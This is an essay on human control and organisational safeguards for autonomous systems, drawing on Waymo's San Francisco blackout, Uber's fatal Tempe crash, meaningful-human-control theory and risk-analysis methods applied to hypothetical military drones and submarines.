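On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out of action. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but as the power cut continued into the evening, they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waited for answers on already congested streets, and Waymo eventually suspended its service.

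Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. This may have made it harder for some cars to contact anyone. Some stationary cars blocked others. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that remote staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because one car may have to move before another can.

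Emergency crews also had trouble reaching Waymo. The head of the city's emergency department said its dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. Waymo told California's regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing, Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand during the worst of the power cut.

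The cars' requests resemble the submarine's rule of asking permission when it is unsure. Such a rule needs few staff as long as the machines are unsure at different times. In San Francisco, a single event made the cars unsure about hundreds or thousands of decisions at once, much as one overheated charger can disable two batteries. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

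It is unclear how much the delays improved safety. Waymo says in its filing that without a manual review of each stop, nobody can be certain that a car needed the help it received. To find out whether the checks prevented collisions, investigators would have to know how often remote staff stopped a car from making a mistake. If staff almost always replied that the car could go, the checks mostly caused congestion.

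ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo responded by making it possible to tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without contacting remote staff. Replacing thousands of small human decisions with one large one should prevent a similar backlog, but a mistaken instruction would now affect every car at once.

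Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automation, drew a different lesson. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she said that regulators need to control how companies use remote staff. The two responses are compatible, since a regulator could require a company to show that its staff can handle a citywide emergency or that its cars can manage without them.

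### What makes human control meaningful

Supporters of human control can reply that these failures involved control in name only. An operator who can't see the diver, doesn't understand the software or has only two seconds to respond isn't really in control. The phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, expresses this objection, but for years few people defined it precisely.

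*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control. The first is *tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its environment. If a commander would call off a strike because children are present, the drone must behave differently when children are present, and for the right reason. The paper describes an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. Similarly, a drone that recognised barracks by the trucks parked outside might bomb a hospital where trucks were making a delivery.

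The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible. If the programmers know the drone's limits but think safe use is the commanders' job, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the drone, nobody meets the condition.

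On this account, a human decision before each detonation is neither necessary nor sufficient. An operator who approves every request without understanding the sonar fails the tracing condition. A commander might satisfy it by learning that the submarine can't detect divers near the seabed and sending it only where nobody dives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise suggest that self-driving cars which can't cope with cyclists could have separate lanes.

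The philosophers explain well why pressing a button isn't control, but they leave open how reliably a system must respond to the relevant reasons, and so how much control is enough. Much of the tracking condition concerns whether the machine works properly, so better target recognition would help satisfy it as much as a better operator would. They also acknowledge that meaningful control doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because a commander could deliberately use a drone for an unlawful attack.

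In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to turn the two conditions into a procedure. Designers first list everyone who can influence the system, from the operator to manufacturers, trainers, regulators and the wider public. For each, they ask what that person or organisation can change, how quickly, and with what knowledge. They then look for gaps in the chain of control and decide where a backup, such as a remote supervisor, is necessary. The framework also includes ways to improve control over time, such as training the operator or updating the software after a mistake.

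Calvert also describes an earlier proposal for weapons that distinguishes three policies. The table applies them to the submarine.

| Policy | What a person does | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed autonomy | Limits where, when and against what the submarine may act | Accurate knowledge before launch |
| Denied autonomy | Decides on every detonation | A link, time and a clear sonar picture |
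| Supervised autonomy | Watches and intervenes when necessary | A constant link and sustained attention |

Boxed autonomy looks the most promising underwater, since it doesn't depend on a communications link or on anyone's attention during the mission. Its weakness is that the situation may change after launch.

Calvert built the framework from earlier literature and did not test whether it reduces accidents. It prompts a company to consider whether its remote supervisors can intervene, but it has no formula for how many machines each can handle. A company could complete the exercise using an ordinary day's workload and still have its cars stranded in a power cut.

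### Responsibility without greater accuracy

Some supporters of requiring a human decision would want one even if it prevented no accidents, because they think somebody must be answerable when a machine kills the wrong person. They argue that a machine can't feel guilt or stand trial, and that it would be unfair to punish someone who could neither foresee nor prevent the death. They conclude that even if the machine is very accurate, at least one human must have enough knowledge and power to be fairly held responsible.

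This argument supports having a responsible human somewhere, but it doesn't show that the human must approve each strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that some scholars insist on a human decision shortly before every attack, while another thinks it is enough for commanders to follow proper procedures when they choose a target and a weapon. The two philosophers accept that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough. Elish's work gives a further reason not to hold the last person to press a button solely responsible, since that person may have had the least control over what went wrong.

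Responsibility may also prevent some harm. An officer who expects to answer for civilian deaths has a motive to ask how the drone was tested and to refuse to launch it in conditions the tests did not cover. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard such precautions as part of the purpose of tracing, along with finding someone to blame afterwards.

The difficult case is when the responsible human makes the results worse. Suppose a drone acting alone would hit the wrong building in 2 strikes out of 100, and a pilot with the final say would raise this to 3 by sometimes overruling it wrongly. Anyone who still insists on the pilot must believe that having someone to hold responsible is worth one more wrong strike in every hundred. That is a coherent moral position, but it can't be defended as a way to prevent accidents, and it seems to be a minority view among Americans, judging by the experiment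 on armed drones.

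## What organisational measures add

An air force has to decide how many drones each operator watches, how long a shift lasts and which places are off limits before an operator can approve or veto a strike. These decisions are organisational measures. They affect every mission and are usually made long before launch, whereas an operator's veto affects only one strike. The main kinds are limits on where the machine may operate, training, staffing, the reporting of near misses and the power to stop a programme. They can help an operator catch mistakes, but some prevent accidents without any operator, for example by keeping the machine away from people.

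### The Tempe collision

Uber's fatal crash in Tempe shows the danger of relying on a human supervisor while neglecting the organisation around that person. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide, lit road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

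| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
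| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time to stop but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

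The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms, and it gave the driver no warning during that second. By then the car could not stop in time, and for that situation Uber's design called for an alarm and a gradual slowdown rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

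A rough calculation shows how much that second mattered. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the most the software allowed, its speed on reaching that point would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or about 18 mph. It would also have arrived 0.4 seconds later, which is long enough to walk nearly two feet. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reports that, by the police's calculation, Herzberg needed only another 2.1 feet to get clear. Real brakes take time to act, and the software also limited how abruptly they could come on, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

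The safety driver, who was streaming a television show on a phone, looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began about six seconds before the crash and lasted about five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

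In October 2017 Uber reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one, while General Motors' self-driving affiliate, Cruise, used two. According to Fortune (2019), the Uber unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Macrae, relying partly on press reports, adds that staff had no authority to halt testing if they thought the cars unsafe. A manager had also complained that near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, went unreviewed for days. In November 2017 managers reportedly set a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride, and engineers removed the emergency braking a few days later.

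### Which measures would have blocked it

The table sets out the main causes and a measure of each kind that might have blocked them.

| Cause | Technology-centred measure | Organisational measure |
|---|---|---|
| The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions | Keep them when the classification changes | Require new software to pass track tests with people crossing mid-road |
| Uber did not design for people crossing away from crosswalks | Predict that anyone in the road may cross it | Make engineers respond to drivers' reports of such people |
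| The car waited a second and then did not brake hard | Brake hard at once, or leave Volvo's own emergency braking on | Let a safety team veto changes made for passengers' comfort |
| The driver watched a phone | Detect where the driver is looking | Keep two operators in the car and review the camera footage |
| Nobody outside Uber examined the plan for testing | None | Require a permit that depends on a plan for inattentive drivers |

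Better technology alone would very probably have saved Herzberg. Uber changed its software after the crash and told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, in 20 variations of the crash. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Even a much worse result would have been better than what happened. The simulation may have been optimistic, because it assumed perfect sensors and the car approached her at slightly above 43 mph, the maximum speed Volvo designed the pedestrian function for.

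Uber and Volvo switched Volvo's system off because both companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber made the system available during automated driving, so it could evidently have solved the problem earlier if somebody had insisted.

A company has to find faults and decide which are urgent before a crash, when the right technical corrections are less obvious than they are afterwards. Organisational measures could have given Uber somebody to do this. The necessary knowledge already existed within the company. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks and were trained to watch for them. The software designers could have learned this from the drivers.

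The effect of a second operator is harder to estimate. If that person had looked away as often as the driver did, and independently of her, nobody would have been watching about 12% of the time (0.34²) instead of 34%. The improvement might have been larger, because few people would stream a television show beside a colleague, but two bored colleagues can also distract each other.

IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the failures of the software and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem", an ineffective safety culture. This explains why so many things went wrong at once, but it's too general to act on. A company can at least adopt a rule that any driver may ground the fleet, and an inspector can check that it has done so.

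### Five sources of risk

To make the general explanation more specific, Macrae analysed 48 documents about the crash, including investigators' files, Uber's safety reviews and press reports, and sorted what went wrong into 24 patterns under five sources of risk. The last column of the table applies each source to the minesweeping submarine.

| Source | Where the risk comes from | Example at Uber | A question for the submarine's owners |
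|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Interactions between parts of the technical and social system | Wrong classifications prevented the software from predicting Herzberg's path, which prevented early braking | Does one bad sonar reading corrupt every later step? |
| Organisational | How people supervise, manage and regulate the system | Uber put a single operator in each car and rarely checked on that person | Who notices if the operator stops paying attention? |
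| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | The car could not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable | Can the submarine cancel a detonation? |
| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know about the system | Near misses reportedly waited days for review | Has anyone tested it near divers? |
| Cultural | Shared values, beliefs and habits | Managers reportedly prized the number of miles driven | Do crews earn praise for speed or for accuracy? |

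The sources overlap a good deal. Uber's one-second delay appears in three of them, as a structural feature that let a small problem grow, as an organisational failure to tell the driver about the hazard, and as a technological choice to make the ride smoother. Because of this overlap, the fact that only five of the 24 patterns are technological does not show that most of the risk at Uber was social. The scheme works better as a checklist for people who would otherwise look only at the software.

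Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from one crash and partly from contested press reports. One crash also can't show which patterns are dangerous, because other companies may have had ambitious deadlines and slow reviews without killing anyone. This crash was the subject of 48 reports, but nobody documented those companies in similar detail.

### Human and low-technology backups

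Macrae (2024) then applied the scheme to English healthcare in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*. He interviewed 35 people between 2019 and 2021. Seventeen were regulators, and most of the others were clinicians, managers and developers. Many interviewees had in mind software that looks for signs of disease in medical images.

Interviewees worried about hospitals that rely on such software without a fallback. In what one interviewee called "hard" triage, the software removes apparently normal X-rays from the list and no clinician ever sees them. A hospital might also reorganise around software that reads scans in seconds, while the patient is still in the room. If the supplier then goes out of business, the hospital may have too few people left who can read the scans. Interviewees were much less worried where "everything eventually gets a human report" or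 where hospitals deliberately maintained human skills.

Macrae recommends combining the software with other safeguards, including simple, low-tech ones. For a navy, this could mean keeping some crewed minehunters and the people who know how to run them. Unlike an operator who approves each detonation, this backup allows the navy to withdraw the submarine altogether. A commander with no other way to clear a channel will find it very hard to withdraw a submarine that has started making odd mistakes.

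One clinician suggested a continuing audit of 10% of the images. If the software reads 100,000 scans and misses a serious disease in 100 of them, auditors who make no mistakes will find about 10 of those cases and the rest will stay undetected. The audit does little for individual patients, but ten similar misses could reveal a fault that engineers can then correct for everyone. Checking only the scans the software is unsure about would be worse because, as a developer warned, neural networks "can be highly confident *and* wrong", and the submarine's 99% threshold has the same weakness.

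These interviews with people who deal with the technology are useful for identifying what might go wrong. They are not evidence that backups reduce harm, because Macrae did not compare hospitals with and without backups. He also began the analysis with his five sources as headings, so it's unsurprising that the answers fitted under them, though he added two patterns, biased data and exaggerated claims by suppliers.

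### A robot swarm in a cloakroom

In *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024) used Macrae's scheme to examine a system before it had caused any harm. SOTEC is an acronym of the scheme's five sources of risk. The system was a swarm of 20 small robots that engineers at the University of Bristol were building to carry coats and bags in a public cloakroom. For each pattern, a social scientist on the team wrote an imaginary accident or failure, asked the engineers whether it was plausible, revised it and added a requirement that might prevent it.

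Some of the scenarios are technical, such as a robot with a broken camera that behaves as though it were carrying a container, so that other robots give way to it and clutter the floor. Others would be easy to miss in an analysis of components. A lone operator might overlook a warning after nine hours on duty. A company that counts containers might put each scarf in its own container to improve its figures, which would fill the room with unnecessary traffic. The corresponding requirements include limits on shifts, a second operator and regular review of what the company measures.

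The engineers recognised 22 of the 24 patterns. The team renamed the other two to suit an early-stage project and rejected none. This is weak support for the scheme, since people can imagine almost any failure if someone describes it well. The exercise was useful because it produced concerns about staffing and incentives while the robots were still in the laboratory and changes were easy to make. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the engineers' assumptions, and note that none had an evident disability, which matters because the robots will move around people's feet.

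Many of the requirements are also vague. One is that safety must not depend on "unrealistic" vigilance, but it doesn't include the figure a regulator would need for how long a person can realistically watch 20 robots.

### Deriving requirements for the armed drone

System-theoretic process analysis, which grew out of Leveson's work, leads to more specific requirements. It looks for unsafe instructions and missing information as well as broken parts, so it covers accidents in which every component is reliable. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps. The following example, whose details and figures are all invented, applies them to the armed drone.

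Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. For the drone, these might be the death of a civilian, the loss of the aircraft, and the death of soldiers whom a strike would have protected. One hazard that could lead to the first loss is the drone releasing a bomb while civilians are near the target.

They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. Suppose the drone chooses its own targets but an operator can abort a strike.

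| Controller | Controls | Instructions | Information that comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Commander | Rules on where and when to use the drone | Reports of strikes and near misses |
| Commander | Operator | Start, limit or cancel the mission | The operator's reports, intelligence |
| Operator | Drone's software | Launch, abort | Video, the chosen target |
| Drone's software | Engine, steering and bomb release | Fly, turn, release | Camera and navigation data |

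In the third step, analysts ask how each instruction could be unsafe. An operator could fail to abort when civilians are present, abort a strike that soldiers urgently need, or abort too late. In the last step, analysts work out why these unsafe actions might happen. The table lists possible reasons for one unsafe control action, the operator's failure to abort after civilians have entered the target area.

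| Why the operator does not abort | Technical requirement | Organisational requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The video has frozen | The drone aborts if the picture is more than two seconds old | Crews practise losing the video |
| The operator expects the software to abort by itself | The screen marks every person the software has detected | Training includes the software's known mistakes |
| The operator is busy with four other drones | The drone circles until the operator is free | Nobody supervises more than one strike at a time |
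| An aid agency has warned headquarters, but the operator doesn't know | Warnings appear directly on the operator's screen | An officer on duty must pass on every warning |

Most of these causes involve no broken part. The analysis also shows when an attentive operator can't help. Suppose the picture takes 2 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 6 seconds to notice a civilian and decide, the order takes 2 seconds to reach the drone, and the bomb falls for 20 seconds. The operator then can't protect anyone who comes into view less than 30 seconds before the explosion. In 30 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 metres, and a car at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres.

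Software that reacted instantly would save 10 of the 30 seconds, but the car would still travel 300 metres while the bomb fell. The air force could solve this technically by buying a bomb that someone can steer away as it falls. Otherwise the commander has to keep the drone away from targets near open roads, an organisational measure that works even if the operator is not alert.

The method's main weakness is that it gives no probabilities. It produces a long list of requirements without indicating which would save the most lives, so a buyer on a limited budget has to guess or find other evidence. It also depends on analysts who can imagine how a mission could go wrong. Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies for their first reactions to this method and to an older one that lists component failures. The researchers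 report that such methods could give companies a useful structure but would be difficult to fit into the industry's fast pace. The study did not test whether the methods made products safer.

### Compliance and production pressure

Organisational measures work only if people comply with them. Uber's driver had completed a three-week training course, travelled the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance. Uber also banned phone use. A rule is more reliable if a machine enforces it or a supervisor regularly checks that people follow it. Checking requires staff, though, and managers can cut staff when money is short.

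Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026) that this kind of erosion is common. They draw six lessons from disasters in fields such as nuclear power, spaceflight and banking. Organisations underestimate risks. Incentives reward growth and speed over safety. Constant haste uses up safety margins. Staff hide bad news. Components that work individually can form an unsafe system. Designers pass difficult decisions down to operators, who then become moral crumple zones.

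The loss of the submarine USS *Scorpion* illustrates the effect of haste. The US Navy shortened the vessel's overhaul under the pressure of the Cold War and left out safety-critical work, and the submarine was later lost. Silicon Valley Bank shows how an organisation can dismiss a warning. When an internal test found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. Rates did rise, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the department changed the model.

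Kroll and colleagues write that people knew about such dangers beforehand and did not act on them. That is true of these cases, but a study of disasters leaves out the many warnings organisations receive about things that never happen. It therefore can't show how often haste or ignored warnings lead to disaster, or how many warnings an organisation would have to act on to prevent a disaster.

Their most useful suggestion is that managers should commit themselves before they are under pressure. Large internet companies do this with an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for 0.001 × 43,200 ≈ 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it is down for longer, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can often overrule them, but only through a deliberately burdensome procedure.

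An air force could decide in advance to ground its drones after three near misses in a month, but crews would then have a strong reason not to report the third. Aviation and medicine have tried to solve this problem by protecting people who report mistakes, and drone crews would need the same protection under such a rule.

### How much evidence there is

Few studies test whether organisational measures prevent accidents. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of team training substantially improved safety when they helped junior staff challenge senior ones and gave everyone a shared understanding of the situation. They also cite experiments where appointing a devil's advocate had little effect because colleagues knew the dissent wasn't sincere. An air force that orders an officer to criticise every mission may therefore gain little. Kroll and colleagues accept that research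 on whether people feel safe to speak up has more often measured productivity and profit than safety.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which checks work on submarines' hulls, has a more impressive record. The *Scorpion* is the only submarine under the programme that the navy has lost in an accident. That suggests rigorous checks can work for decades in a large organisation, but submarines and their equipment also improved over that period, and there is no comparable fleet without the programme.

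Part of the trouble is that researchers have seldom studied the work systems around autonomous technology. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 projects on the safety of autonomous systems and found only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, that used a method to study the wider work system. That count may be slightly low, since by their own description a project on medication also concentrated on the clinic rather than the technology. Even so, the imbalance is striking in a programme that set out to combine several disciplines.

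The other difficulty is that accidents can be too rare to show whether a measure works. Suppose that a submarine has one accident in 10,000 missions and that better training would halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a navy would need about 470,000 missions with the training and as many without it, which is more than any navy will ever run. Counting near misses is quicker, but a rise in reports can mean either that the submarine has become more dangerous or that crews are reporting near misses more honestly.

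A navy could instead test the step that the training should improve, by placing dummy divers near practice mines and measuring the share that crews notice. If training raised that share from 70% to 90%, about 62 trials with trained crews and 62 with untrained ones would give the same chance of detecting the difference.
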